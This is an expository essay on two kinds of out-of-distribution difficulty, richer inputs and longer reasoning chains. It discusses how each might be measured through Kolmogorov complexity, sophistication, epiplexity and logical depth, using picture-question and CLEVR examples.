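# Richer inputs and longer reasoning as two kinds of distribution shift, and what each tests

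## Distribution shift and the two ways a test can be harder than training

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learning system learned from and the data people test or use it on. Often the data look different, as when a system trained on sharp photographs is tested on blurred ones, or one trained on newspaper prose is given chat messages. The problems can also be harder, in two ways. The input can contain more for the system to represent than any training input did, as when a picture of a crowded room follows pictures of single objects. Or the answer can take a longer chain of inference than any in training, as when a theorem needs a proof of a hundred steps and no proof in the training data had more than ten. Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, called these the representational and computational forms of "complexity out-of-distribution".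 Plainer names are *richness shift* for the first and *depth shift* for the second.

### Training data, test data and support

A training distribution assigns a probability to every possible pair of an input and its correct answer, and the training examples are a sample from it. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for predicting how models will perform on unfamiliar data, writes the training distribution as $P^{tr}(X,Y)$ and the test distribution as $P^{te}(X,Y)$, where $X$ is the input and $Y$ is the outcome. A test is in-distribution when the two are the same, and the usual way to make one is to shuffle a dataset and set part of it aside. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) recounts how language researchers relied on these random splits for decades, until a series of studies found that systems with top scores on them failed on data that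 differed from the training data in genre, topic or structure.

The loosest definition of an out-of-distribution (OOD) test requires only that the test distribution differ from the training distribution, $P^{te} \neq P^{tr}$. Raising the share of cat pictures from 50% to 60% is enough to meet it. A stricter definition uses the *support* of a distribution, the set of cases with probability above zero. If training pictures contain between one and ten objects, a picture of thirty lies outside the support, however many training pictures anyone collects. According to *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on models that can represent their own uncertainty, some researchers count only classes absent from training as OOD, while others include a new style, context or domain. For questions about difficulty, the useful definition is a test on cases that the training distribution never or almost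 never produces. The "almost never" is needed because a distribution might give thirty-object pictures a probability of one in a billion, which would put them inside the support but leave them missing from every real training set.

Success on such a test has a simple measure. Hashemi, Teska and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical Attention*, a study of neural networks that learn classical algorithms, define the OOD risk of a model $h$ as its average loss on the test distribution:

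$$R_{D_{te}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{te}}\,[\,\ell(h(x),y)\,]$$

Here $\ell$ is the penalty for the model's answer. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. A model generalises out of distribution if this risk stays comparable to its risk on the training distribution. By this definition, a model with 60% accuracy on both distributions generalises, but one that drops from 99% to 70% does not.

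It is harder to tell whether a test falls outside the training distribution than these definitions suggest. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran more than 700 tests that count as OOD by the field's rules of thumb. For each one, they trained a model without a whole group of materials, such as every compound containing a certain element, and tested it on that group. In the tests that left out one element at a time from a large materials database, a graph neural network scored an R² above 0.95 (1 is perfect prediction) on 85% of those tests. Most of the 700 tests measured interpolation, because they contained materials from regions that the training data covered well.

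Part of the explanation is how a model encodes its input. If it describes atoms by their electronegativity and place in the periodic table, an element missing from training falls between its neighbours, whereas if it gives each element an arbitrary symbol, it has no information about a new one. The same paper reports a dispute over materials with five or more elements. Other researchers had left these materials out of training, tested on them, and presented the good results as an emergent ability. Critics answered that interactions among many elements follow from interactions among few. If the critics are right, making an input richer by adding parts does not by itself put it beyond what training covered.

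### One picture question in four versions

An example task uses a picture of coloured objects on a plain table. One object is a star, and every object has an arrow painted on it that points to another. The task is to start at the star, follow a given number of arrows, and name the colour of the last object. Following an arrow is one *hop*, a step from an object to a related one. The picture can contain 3 or 30 objects, and the path can have one hop or five.

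| | One hop | Five hops |
|---|---|---|
| **3 objects** | Find the star, follow its arrow, name the colour | Find the star, follow five arrows in turn, name the colour |
| **30 objects** | The same single arrow, with 28 objects that play no part | Five arrows in turn, with at least 24 objects that play no part |

Suppose all the training examples come from the top left cell. A test from the bottom left cell is a richness shift, a test from the top right cell is a depth shift, and a test from the bottom right cell combines both. Objects irrelevant to the answer are *distractors*.

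Under the richness shift, the inference still involves one arrow and one colour, but the system has to keep more positions, colours and arrows apart in an image of the same size. Under the depth shift, the picture could be one from the training set, but the system has to follow more arrows in sequence, and it cannot begin the fifth hop until it has the result of the fourth. A network that learned to follow an arrow and can repeat the operation can do this without learning anything new, but having learned to map the picture straight to the colour of the star's neighbour doesn't help.

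That contrast is the starting point of *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a theoretical paper on chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. Without those steps, the model has to learn the whole mapping from problem to answer, and the training data may contain no examples of that mapping for long problems. Chain of thought lets the model combine local steps of a kind that the training data did cover. The paper also derives a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error on training data and on new data. For $T$ steps and $n$ training samples per kind of step, the bound contains a term that grows as $\sqrt{T/n}$, so quadrupling the number of steps doubles that term.

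A problem can lie outside the support of the training distribution even when each of its steps lies inside it. Something similar may be true of richer inputs. If a system examines one object at a time, the crops it gets from a picture of thirty objects resemble those from a picture of three.

The top right cell needs some care to build because a five-hop path through three objects has to revisit some of them, and a solver that detects the loop can work out the end point without following every arrow. Using solid and dashed arrows, with a prescribed order for following them, would remove most of these shortcuts. But the five-hop question would then take more words than the one-hop question, so the two would differ in length as well as in number of hops.

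### Where the distinction comes from

Samiei and colleagues point out that research on learning has settled notions of in-distribution and OOD testing, while "reasoning ability" has no agreed definition or metric. They criticize the benchmarks that claim to measure it. Many score only the final answer, not how the model reached it, and most are limited to mathematics and programming. The benchmarks also don't account for how difficulty is distributed across their problems, so a high average earned mostly on easy items can hide the point at which a model starts to fail. Their example is a set of school word problems sorted by number of arithmetic operations.

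They describe the gap with two terms from cognitive psychology. *System 1* is fast, intuitive and works by recognising patterns, while *System 2* is slow and deliberate and builds solutions in several steps. In machines, System 1 corresponds to a network that maps an input to an output through a fixed amount of computation, such as an image classifier, and System 2 to a procedure that generates a sequence of steps. The same kind of task can call for either system. Most people recall 3 × 4 but have to calculate 47 × 89. They say that object recognition, a standard System 1 task, also comes to need System 2 when a scene contains dozens of overlapping objects.

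The main claim of Samiei and colleagues, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, is that reasoning ability is generalisation to greater complexity: a model reasons to the extent that its performance holds up on problems whose simplest solution is more complex than that of any training problem. They formalise this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. They argue that a model trained on worked solutions may have memorised the short ones. An in-distribution test cannot expose this, because its solutions are no more complex than those in training, but a test with more complex solutions can. Enlarging the training set is not enough, since someone can always construct a problem more complex than everything in it. The model needs a suitable *inductive bias*, a built-in preference for certain kinds of solution, that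 lets it extend its computation as far as the problem requires. They also posit that a model with guaranteed generalisation of this kind on some task would solve every instance of that task.

The point about training data is correct for a task with no upper limit on complexity, but it matters much less when there is a limit in practice. If nobody ever needs more than twenty hops, training on problems of up to twenty hops may be enough, even if the model fails on longer ones.

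Defining reasoning as this sort of generalisation is a proposal about how to use the word, and it has some odd consequences. A model that finds an ingenious three-step proof that everyone had missed gets no credit for reasoning if three-step proofs were common in training. A model that confuses small objects in a crowded picture counts as a weak reasoner, though its only problem may be its vision. Reporting richness and depth separately solves the second problem but not the first.

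Samiei and colleagues define the two shifts separately, but they also call them "two sides of the same coin", because a richer input may require longer reasoning and longer reasoning may call for richer representations. Either shift can occur without the other, however. In the arrow task, adding 27 objects leaves the one-hop path the same length. In one of Samiei and colleagues' own examples, a path-finding model can be given a graph about the same size as its training graphs but with a much larger diameter, so the route takes many more steps to compute.

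### Shifts of other kinds

Vision researchers have studied *changed appearance* more than any other shift. If we add coloured streaks to the three-object picture and ask the one-hop question, the objects and the path stay the same and only the pixels differ. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) classify their image distortions as covariate shift, in which $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. Richness and depth shifts usually fit that definition too, because the rule that leads from picture to answer does not change. The term therefore does not distinguish these shifts, and we have to specify what changed in the input.

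The work of Li and colleagues also shows that whether an image is OOD depends on the model's training data. An older benchmark, ImageNet-C, added blur and noise to photographs, which was a shift for models trained on clean images. Training data drawn from the whole web includes plenty of blur, and the scores of models trained on it have levelled off on ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues had to invent six highly artificial distortions to get outside that data, and even on those the best models matched or beat the best human observers. Tests based on object counts and hop counts become outdated in the same way, since a picture of thirty objects is a richness shift only for a model trained only on pictures with fewer.

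With *changed correlations*, features that went together in training no longer do in the test. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Super-CLEVR*, a benchmark of questions about computer-generated pictures of vehicles, give the example of a model that has learned from red bicycles and blue cars and then has to recognise blue bicycles and red cars. In a clean case, 95% of the stars in training are yellow, but only half of those in the test are. Every combination in the test already occurred in training, so the support is unchanged, and the question still takes one hop among three objects. Accuracy can still fall a long way. One model trained on Super-CLEVR pictures with very uneven frequencies scored 91% on pictures with the same frequencies and about 61% on pictures of the rare shapes, colours and materials.

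*Systematicity* is the ability to handle new combinations of known parts. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" and so also understands "brown cat". In the picture task, training would include yellow stars and blue cubes but never a blue star. If every training bicycle is red, a blue bicycle is both a new combination and a broken correlation, so the clean example of a correlation shift needs 95% of training bicycles to be red, not 100%.

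Hupkes and colleagues tested systematicity with an artificial language of string-editing commands, in which "swap F G H" yields "H G F". They removed every training sequence containing any of four chosen pairs of adjacent commands, then tested on sequences that contained those pairs. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, got 92% of sequences right on an ordinary random split and 72% on this one. However, a new combination is not necessarily more complex. For example, a brown cat is no harder to describe than a brown dog. Samiei and colleagues therefore distinguish systematicity from their own notion, which puts no limit on how complex the test problems become.

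*Productivity* is the ability to handle sequences longer than those in training. It does not imply systematicity, because some generalisation outside language follows no rules, as *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) points out. Depth is also different from length, and Samiei and colleagues separate the two with a long string of repeated letters and a short logic puzzle. Naming the first letter of "aaaaa…" is no harder at ten thousand letters than at ten. Suppose instead that three people each either always lie or always tell the truth. Ann says that Bob lies, Bob says that Cy lies, and Cy says that Ann and Bob both lie. If Ann is truthful, then Bob lies, so Cy is truthful, so Ann lies, a contradiction. Ann must therefore be lying, which makes Bob truthful and Cy a liar. This puzzle fits in a line of text, but each step of the solution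 depends on the one before.

The input and the question together determine depth, the number of reasoning steps a problem requires. A string of ten thousand letters is easy if the question about it is easy, but a solver that counts its letters one by one needs ten thousand steps. Length and richness can also vary separately in images, since an image with thirty objects can have exactly as many pixels as an image with three.

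### Tests that mix several shifts

The figure Samiei and colleagues use to introduce their idea increases both the richness of the input and the length of the reasoning. The training questions take few hops and are about a simple scene, while the test questions take many hops and are about a busier scene with more people and objects. Their caption mentions the clutter, but a model could fail such a test because of either the clutter or the extra hops.

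Other mixtures are easier to overlook. Thirty objects in an image of fixed size have to be smaller than three would be, or overlap, so a richness shift tends to change appearance too. Super-CLEVR limited how far objects could hide one another. When it varied how often each shape, colour and material occurred, it left the mix of sizes unchanged because small objects are harder to recognise. A change of appearance can also make the input richer. Two of the six LAION-C distortions paste image patches or geometric figures over the photograph, which gives the model more things to represent.

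Questions that need more reasoning steps are usually longer, and a five-hop question in ordinary words may put relation words in orders that never appeared in training. A question can also be longer without needing more steps. For example, "What color is the large bus behind the cyan car" has redundant detail if the picture contains only one bus. Li and colleagues varied this redundancy separately from visual complexity, meaning differently coloured parts and added textures on the same objects in the same layout. When redundancy differed between training and test, a conventional network called FiLM lost 21% of its accuracy, while NSCL, which runs each question as a program of explicit steps, lost under 1%. When visual complexity differed, FiLM lost 4% and NSCL almost 16%. Either model could therefore come out ahead on a benchmark that made both the pictures busier and the questions wordier,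 depending on how much it changed each.

The productivity test in *Compositionality decomposed* shows how hard it is to separate length from nesting depth, even for designers who are looking for the problem. Hupkes and colleagues trained on sequences with up to eight commands and tested on sequences with nine to 35. This raised the average length from 16 to 33 symbols and the average nesting depth from 3.9 to 8.2. The transformer's accuracy was 50%, compared with 30% for a recurrent network and 31% for a convolutional one.

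Long sequences are difficult even for a model trained on them, so the paper also compares these results with those of models trained on the full range. At every number of commands, the transformer did worse without long training examples. The other two networks did about as well without them, which suggests that most of their trouble with many commands came from the difficulty of the sequences rather than their absence from training. When the results were sorted by length or nesting depth, all three networks did worse without long training examples at nearly every value. That comparison is less well controlled, because a twenty-symbol sequence in the productivity test always contains at least nine commands, while one in the ordinary test may contain far fewer.

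## What makes an input rich, and how richness is measured

A picture of thirty objects seems richer than a picture of three, but it is harder to compare a crowded room with a patterned carpet, or a sharp photograph with a grainy one. Samiei and colleagues put all inputs on one scale with Kolmogorov complexity. They define the representational complexity of an input $x$ as

$$K(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}$$

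Here $x$ is the input written as a string of bits, such as an image file. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and $U(p)$ is its output when it runs the program $p$. $|p|$ is the length of $p$ in bits, and $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that reproduces the input exactly. $K(x)$ is tiny for an all-white image, which a short loop can print, but large for an image without any pattern, because the program has to contain every pixel.

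A richness shift occurs when a test input needs a longer description than any training input:

$$K(x_{test}) > \max_{x_{train} \in D_{train}} K(x_{train})$$

$D_{train}$ is the set of training inputs, and the right-hand side is the complexity of the most complex one.

$K(x)$ depends on the choice of machine $U$. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) restates the standard result that switching machines changes $K(x)$ by at most a constant, which is the same for every $x$. This hardly matters for long strings, but a test image that exceeds the training maximum by a few bits on one machine may fall below it on another. Some of a program's length also comes from arbitrary conventions. The online essay *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* gives the example of a program that draws a 3D scene. The programmer has to choose where to put the zero point and which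 way the axes run, and these choices lengthen the code without making it more complicated in the way that extra loops do.

$K(x)$ is also uncomputable. A compression program gives an upper bound: if an image compresses to 40,000 bytes, its $K(x)$ is at most 40,000 bytes plus the length of the decompressor. Lower bounds are much harder to get. Gregory Chaitin proved that every formal system has a limit $L$ such that the system cannot prove $K(x) > L$ for any particular string, and according to Finzi and colleagues this limit is often no more than a few thousand bits. Photographs take up hundreds of thousands of bits or more, so nobody can prove that a particular one is nearly as complex as its file size suggests. Samiei and colleagues accept this and treat $K(x)$ as an ideal for which experiments need substitutes, but it has problems even as an ideal.

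### Noise and the training maximum

In white noise, every pixel takes a random value independently of the others. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three eight-bit colour values per pixel, takes up about 1.2 million bits. If all those bits are random, the probability that some program at least 20 bits shorter can print the image is below one in a million. A photograph of a crowded room at the same size has regularities that a program can exploit, so its $K(x)$ is lower. The criterion would therefore count white noise as a richness shift for a model trained on photographs of crowded rooms. If the training set included even one white-noise image, no test image of that size could exceed the training maximum by more than a few bits.

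Camera sensors add noise to photographs. Suppose this noise randomises only the lowest two of the eight bits in each colour value. The shortest program that outputs the photograph then has to contain about 300,000 bits of noise, while the shapes, sizes, materials and colours of ten simple objects take up only about 66 bits (calculated below). A noisy photograph of an empty table in dim light can easily have a higher $K(x)$ than a photograph of a full table in daylight. Finzi and colleagues estimated that over 99% of the information in CIFAR-5M, a large set of small images, is random in the sense that a neural network can't predict it. Most of this random information is the exact values of pixels.

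Rendered images avoid much of this problem. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) made the 100,000 pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders in *CLEVR* by generating random lists of objects and rendering them with software, with small random changes to the lights and camera. The software, the list and the settings together reproduce the picture, so $K(x)$ cannot be much greater than their combined length. That length grows with the number of objects, but anyone who has the list can count the objects instead.

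Using the training maximum as the threshold can misidentify richness shifts even without noise. Suppose that 69,999 training pictures contain at most three objects and one contains thirty. A test on pictures of twenty objects then doesn't count as a richness shift, although the model has seen only one picture with at least that many. The criterion can also be met when nothing has shifted. CLEVR has 70,000 training pictures and 15,000 test pictures. If they all come from the same distribution and no two are equally complex, there is an 18% chance that the richest picture is in the test set and so exceeds the training maximum.

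Both errors arise because the criterion compares individual inputs, while a shift is a difference between distributions. A more robust rule would require most test inputs to exceed a high percentile of richness in the training inputs, such as the 99.9th. This fits the definition of an OOD test as a test on cases that training almost never produced.

### Separating structure from randomness

The usual remedy for noise is to split the description of an object in two. One part describes its structure, and the other picks it out from all the objects with the same structure. As *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023), a history of the idea, recounts, more than one researcher arrived at such two-part descriptions. The length of the structural part is the object's *sophistication*. Finzi and colleagues give a simple version of the definition:

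$$\text{nsoph}_c(x) = \min_S \{K(S) : K(x \mid S) > \log_2 |S| - c\}$$

$S$ is a set of $|S|$ images that includes $x$. $K(S)$ is the length of the shortest program that specifies $S$, $K(x \mid S)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ given $S$, and $c$ is a small allowance. The condition after the colon requires $x$ to be a typical member of $S$, one that takes about as many bits to pick out as any other. Of the sets that meet this condition, the definition uses the one that the shortest program can specify.

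For white noise, $S$ can be the set of all images of that size, which takes very little information to specify. *Meaningful Information*, a mathematical study of sophistication, confirms that strings of maximal Kolmogorov complexity have a sophistication of about zero. It also proves that some strings have almost no accidental information, so the simplest explanation of such a string is the string itself. For a photograph, $S$ might contain every picture of the same scene in the same light with different grain. Sophistication would then include the perspective, the shadows and the shapes of the objects, but not the grain.

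*Effective complexity*, which the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd introduced, replaces the set with a probability distribution. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008) made the definition precise in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*. They start with all the distributions $\mathbb{E}$ under which $x$ is a typical outcome. Each has a complexity $K(\mathbb{E})$ and an entropy $H(\mathbb{E})$, the average number of bits needed to specify an outcome once the distribution is known. They keep those for which $K(\mathbb{E}) + H(\mathbb{E})$ is close to $K(x)$, so describing the image through the distribution wastes few bits. The effective complexity of $x$ is the lowest $K(\mathbb{E})$ among these. They prove that a patternless string of $n$ bits has an effective complexity of at most $\log_2 n$ plus smaller terms. For the noise image above, $\log_2 n$ is about 20 bits.

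*Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure* (2025), a review of complexity measures, describes sophistication as the complexity of the best explanatory model and effective complexity as the complexity of the patterns themselves. The two are mathematically close because both depend on the simplest model that leaves only randomness unexplained. The more useful difference is that effective complexity allows extra constraints. Ay and colleagues imagine a scientist who considers a certain property of the data important and accepts only distributions that make it likely. Adding such a constraint can raise the effective complexity but never lower it. In a photograph of a tree, a botanist might count the arrangement of the leaves as structure, while a surveyor might treat it as chance. According to *Measuring complexity* (2019), Gell-Mann and Lloyd noted that their measure, effective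 complexity, is subjective for this reason.

Both measures are hard to use. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) explains that even approximating sophistication involves two linked searches, one over possible models and one over ways to specify the object given the model. The answer also depends on which models we allow. *Kolmogorov Complexity and Information Content* (2017) notes that if models can be arbitrary programs, we can call a universal computer the "structure" and the entire program for the photograph the "random" part, which gives the structure the same small size for every photograph. *Meaningful Information* prevents this by allowing only models that give an output for every input.

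A deeper problem is that these definitions discard too much to measure richness well. A CLEVR picture with ten objects is a typical member of the set of all ten-object pictures the generator can produce. We can specify that set with the rendering software, the rules for placing objects and the number ten. The colours and shapes of the objects are random choices, so the definitions discard them along with the grain. By this measure, a picture of ten objects is hardly more complex than a picture of three. Constraints can bring the colours and shapes back, but someone must first decide that they matter.

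### What a limited observer can learn

Sophistication and effective complexity also don't account for how long a program takes to run. A short program might generate the swirls in a photograph of cream mixing into coffee by simulating fluid flow from simple initial conditions. A vision model cannot run that simulation, so it has to learn what swirls look like.

Finzi and colleagues address this with *epiplexity*, the structural information that an observer with limited computation can extract from data. For data $X$ and a time limit $T$, they look for the program

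$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \{|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]\}$$

$\mathcal{P}_T$ is the set of programs that run within the limit and assign a probability to every possible value of the data. The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using its probabilities. $P^*$ is the program with the smallest total. Its length is the epiplexity, and the remaining bits are the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that looks random to that observer. The output of a good pseudorandom generator has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program and a seed reproduce it, but nearly all of it is time-bounded entropy for any observer without the time to find the seed.

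Epiplexity can be roughly estimated by training a neural network and recording its loss, the number of bits it needs to encode each new example. The area between the loss curve and its final level approximates the information the network has absorbed. If the loss falls in a straight line from five bits to three over 1,000 examples and then stays there, the estimate is 1,000 bits. On pure noise the loss never falls, so the estimate is zero. Finzi and colleagues also have a more rigorous method, which is typically two to ten times slower and gives lower estimates, but the two usually rank datasets in the same order.

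One test of epiplexity used cellular automata, rows of binary cells that change according to a fixed rule. A language model received a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 updates. It quickly learned rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, and made no progress on rule 30, whose output looks random. It kept improving on rule 54, which mixes order and disorder, and only this rule had high epiplexity. All three rules have very short programs, so Kolmogorov complexity barely distinguishes them.

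In a further experiment with rule 54, the estimate at first rose with the computing budget. Above a certain budget, working through the updates one at a time became the better method, and the estimate dropped abruptly. The same data can therefore be rich for one learner and simple for another. That is reasonable for a theory of learning but awkward for a benchmark, because a single richness score would no longer apply to every model.

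Epiplexity does not fit the criterion of Samiei and colleagues either, because in machine learning $X$ is a whole dataset. The epiplexity of a collection of photographs would include whatever the model learns about edges, materials, lighting and shapes, but a single photograph has no score. Random choices of colour and shape still count as entropy. A set of ten-object pictures would have noticeably higher epiplexity than a set of three-object pictures only if there were more to learn from it, such as how objects look when others partly hide them.

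*Minimum Description Length Clustering to Measure Meaningful Image Complexity* (Mahon and Lukasiewicz, 2023) presents a measure for single images that takes a few seconds to compute. It groups pixels by colour, using the number of groups that gives the shortest total description, and then calculates how much the mixture of groups varies from patch to patch. It repeats this at three larger scales. In white noise, extra groups do not shorten the total description, so all the pixels get the same label and the score is zero. Out of a maximum of 1, photographs from ImageNet averaged 0.80, handwritten digits 0.50 and plain stripes 0.36. A measure based on JPEG file size gave 0.57 to both noise and stripes and only 0.22 to ImageNet. Adding up to 10% noise to real photographs left the clustering-based scores largely unchanged.

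There is no benchmark for image complexity, so Mahon and Lukasiewicz judged their scores mainly by whether they ranked the types of image in a sensible order. They did not test whether ten objects score higher than three. Close-up photographs of repeating textures averaged 0.62, higher than the images of digits, so a woven tablecloth might raise a picture's score without adding an object.

### Counting objects, attributes and relations

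For experiments on images, Samiei and colleagues suggest counting the objects, attributes and relations in the scene. Grain doesn't affect these counts, and research on human perception gives them some support. *Eye of the Beholder* (2025), a paper on the complexity of data visualisations, describes a study in which people ranked pictures of rooms from simple to complex. The rankings depended on the number of objects, but also on clutter, openness, symmetry, organisation and the variety of colours.

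The number of objects in a scene is not enough to measure its richness, as a calculation with CLEVR shows. Each object has one of three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colours, which makes $3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 8 = 96$ combinations. If all are equally likely, specifying one takes $\log_2 96 \approx 6.6$ bits. Ten objects drawn independently take ten times that, about 66 bits. If the ten objects are identical, we specify the combination once, in 6.6 bits, and then the number of objects, which takes three more bits because CLEVR scenes have between three and ten objects.

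We can add positions in the same way. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, each position takes $\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3$ bits, if we ignore the rule that objects may not overlap.

| Scene | Objects | Attributes | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three objects, independent attributes | 3 | 20 bits | 40 bits |
| Ten identical objects, scattered | 10 | 6.6 bits | 133 bits |
| Ten identical objects, evenly spaced in a row | 10 | 6.6 bits | 27 bits |
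| Ten objects, independent attributes, scattered | 10 | 66 bits | 133 bits |

The evenly spaced row needs only a starting point and a second point to fix the spacing, so its ten objects have a shorter description than three scattered ones. This agrees with the finding that symmetry and organisation affect how complex a room looks. But the figures for position depend heavily on how fine the grid is. A grid ten times finer in each direction would add 6.6 bits per scattered object, as many bits as all its attributes take together.

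Counting relations can overstate how rich an input is, because many of them follow from facts already in the description. Ten objects form 45 pairs, and in each pair one object is further left and one is further forward, which gives 90 facts, compared with six for three objects. All 90 follow from the objects' positions, so they add nothing to a description that includes those positions. CLEVR's other kind of relation, having the same colour, size, shape or material, likewise follows from the objects' attributes. In a photograph of people, relations such as "is holding" or "is talking to" may not follow from anything else in the description, in which case they need additional bits.

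The calculation works because Johnson and colleagues designed a world with a fixed list of objects and properties. They note that this list contains everything needed to answer their questions and could replace a system's vision component. Nobody has such a list for an ordinary photograph. A bookshelf can be counted as one object or two hundred, and the number of attributes has no natural limit. Two studies can compare their object counts only if they use the same counting rules. A picture with a short description can still be hard to process, since similar objects can interfere with one another inside a network.

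### Whether to count only what the question needs

One way to decide what matters in a picture is to count only the information needed to answer the question. Answering "How many red things are there?" requires knowing only whether each object is red. With eight equally likely colours, that takes about 0.54 bits per object on average, so ten objects need 5.4 bits instead of 66. This method excludes sensor noise without any theory of randomness, and avoids the dispute about the bookshelf if the question is about the lamp. Finzi and colleagues have a version of epiplexity that includes only the structure needed to predict a label from an image. However, this version measures the program that produces the answer, so it is closer to Samiei and colleagues' separate definition of computational complexity, $K(y \mid x)$, than to a measure of the input's richness.

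Evidence also suggests that a task can need less information from a picture that contains more. In *On the Complexity of Bayesian Generalization*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared the visual complexity of concepts with their "subjective complexity", the length of the description that distinguishes one concept from others. Earlier psychological research had found an inverted-U relationship between the two, in which descriptions were longest for concepts of medium visual complexity. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a ball, which needs one attribute, and a canteen, which needs several, such as serving windows, tables and chairs. A full set of rules for recognising a dog would be too long to be useful, so people rely on its overall look.

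In one study, researchers trained image classifiers on six datasets. They measured a concept's visual complexity by the entropy of its images, and its subjective complexity by the smallest number of the network's internal features needed to identify it. As visual complexity increased, subjective complexity rose on a logarithmic scale from 0.10 for LEGO pictures, the simplest dataset visually, to 5.08 for a dataset of animals. It then fell to 2.74 for places and 1.28 for ImageNet, the most complex visually.

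Despite its name, this "subjective complexity" is measured with classifiers, not people, so the evidence about human perception still comes from the earlier psychology research. There are also only six datasets, and differences between their sets of categories could explain part of the curve. Still, the results are evidence against using pixel statistics as a proxy for the number of attributes a model needs.

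One argument against measuring only relevant richness is that a system has to examine the picture before it knows what is relevant. In the arrow task, a one-hop question involves the star and its neighbour whether the picture has three objects or thirty, so relevant richness stays the same. But the system still has to find the star among the other objects, and if accuracy falls as they are added, relevant richness cannot explain the drop. Relevant richness also rises with depth. A five-hop path that never revisits an object involves six objects, compared with two for a one-hop path, so a depth shift would automatically be a richness shift too.

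To separate the two shifts, it is therefore better to define richness by everything in the scene, under a stated rule for what to count, and to report how much of it is relevant to the question. A picture with 30 objects and a five-hop question would then have a richness of 30, with 6 relevant objects and 24 distractors.

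## What counts as a reasoning step, and how depth is measured

A question in the arrow task states how many hops it needs, but most problems come without a count of steps. One textbook proves a theorem in two pages and another in half a page, and one pupil writes out four lines for a sum that another does mentally. Samiei and colleagues use Kolmogorov complexity for this kind of difficulty too. In the October 2025 version of their paper, the computational complexity of a problem $x$ with solution $y$ is

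$$K(y \mid x) = \min\{|q| : U(x,q) = y\}$$

This definition is the same as that of $K(x)$, except that the program $q$, of length $|q|$, takes the problem as input and must output the solution. As with richness, a test problem counts as a shift if its depth exceeds the training maximum.

### A short program can run for a long time

This definition is inadequate because $|q|$ measures the length of the instructions but not how long the machine takes to carry them out. In long multiplication, the program multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other, then adds up the results in the right columns. Two three-digit numbers require 9 single-digit multiplications and two 3,000-digit numbers require 9 million, but the program is the same. If it is 2,000 bits long, then $K(y \mid x)$ is at most 2,000 for every multiplication problem.

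The same argument applies to any task where one program $q^*$ solves every instance. Then $K(y \mid x) \le |q^*|$ for every instance, and since program lengths are whole numbers of bits, only $|q^*| + 1$ different values are possible. Once the training set contains a problem with the highest value that occurs, no other problem in the task can exceed it. So the claim that someone can always construct a problem more complex than everything in training is false under this definition, at least for multiplication, sorting or finding a path through a graph. It can hold only across tasks, where a new problem may need a longer procedure than any earlier one.

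Program length is a poor guide to how much work a computation takes, as two functions of a square grid of numbers show. For a 2 × 2 grid with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. For larger grids, both add up one product for every way of choosing one number from each row and column, but the determinant gives half of these products a minus sign. The programs that define the two functions are therefore nearly identical. A 20 × 20 grid has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ products. Gaussian elimination, a standard shortcut, computes the determinant with roughly 2,700 multiplications, but the permanent has no comparable shortcut. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, a computer-checked proof that Anthropic released in November 2026 shows that computing the permanent of an $n \times n$ grid with additions and multiplications takes $2^{\Omega((\log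 n)^{4/3})}$ operations, which eventually exceeds any polynomial in $n$.

Short answers create a separate problem because the program $q$ doesn't have to use the picture. The shortest program for an arrow question may just print "blue". With eight possible colours, that takes three bits plus a small overhead, whether the question has five hops or fifty.

Samiei and colleagues' formula needs repair, but their prose describes something closer to the usual idea of a reasoning step. They treat a solution as a program built from a vocabulary of primitives, the basic operations that a solver can perform. In a footnote they allow it to be a "possibly unbounded-length, stepwise program", which fits a calculation written out line by line. For experiments, they suggest measuring the length of the reasoning chain.

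### Counting time as well as length

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of computational work in *Logical Depth and Physical Complexity* (1988). The *logical depth* of an object is the time that a nearly shortest program takes to produce it. A simple version for a problem and its solution is

$$\text{depth}_s(y \mid x) = \min\{\text{time}(q) : U(x,q) = y,\ |q| \le K(y \mid x) + s\}$$

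The allowance $s$ is needed because the shortest program can be extremely slow. This can happen with a determinant if the entries are long numbers and a program that prints the stored result would be longer than one that computes it. Suppose the program that adds up every product is 200 bits shorter than Gaussian elimination. With $s = 100$, only the slow method qualifies, so a 20 × 20 determinant looks enormously deep. With $s = 300$, Gaussian elimination also qualifies, and the depth drops to a few thousand multiplications.

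Logical depth is a useful measure for multiplying two 3,000-digit numbers. Their product takes about 20,000 bits to store, so every program near the minimum length has to carry out the multiplication, and the running time grows with the number of digits. The product of two three-digit numbers takes only about 20 bits, so the shortest program just prints it. The shortest program also just prints the answer when it is a colour, a yes or no, or the letter of a multiple-choice option, so most benchmark questions have almost no logical depth.

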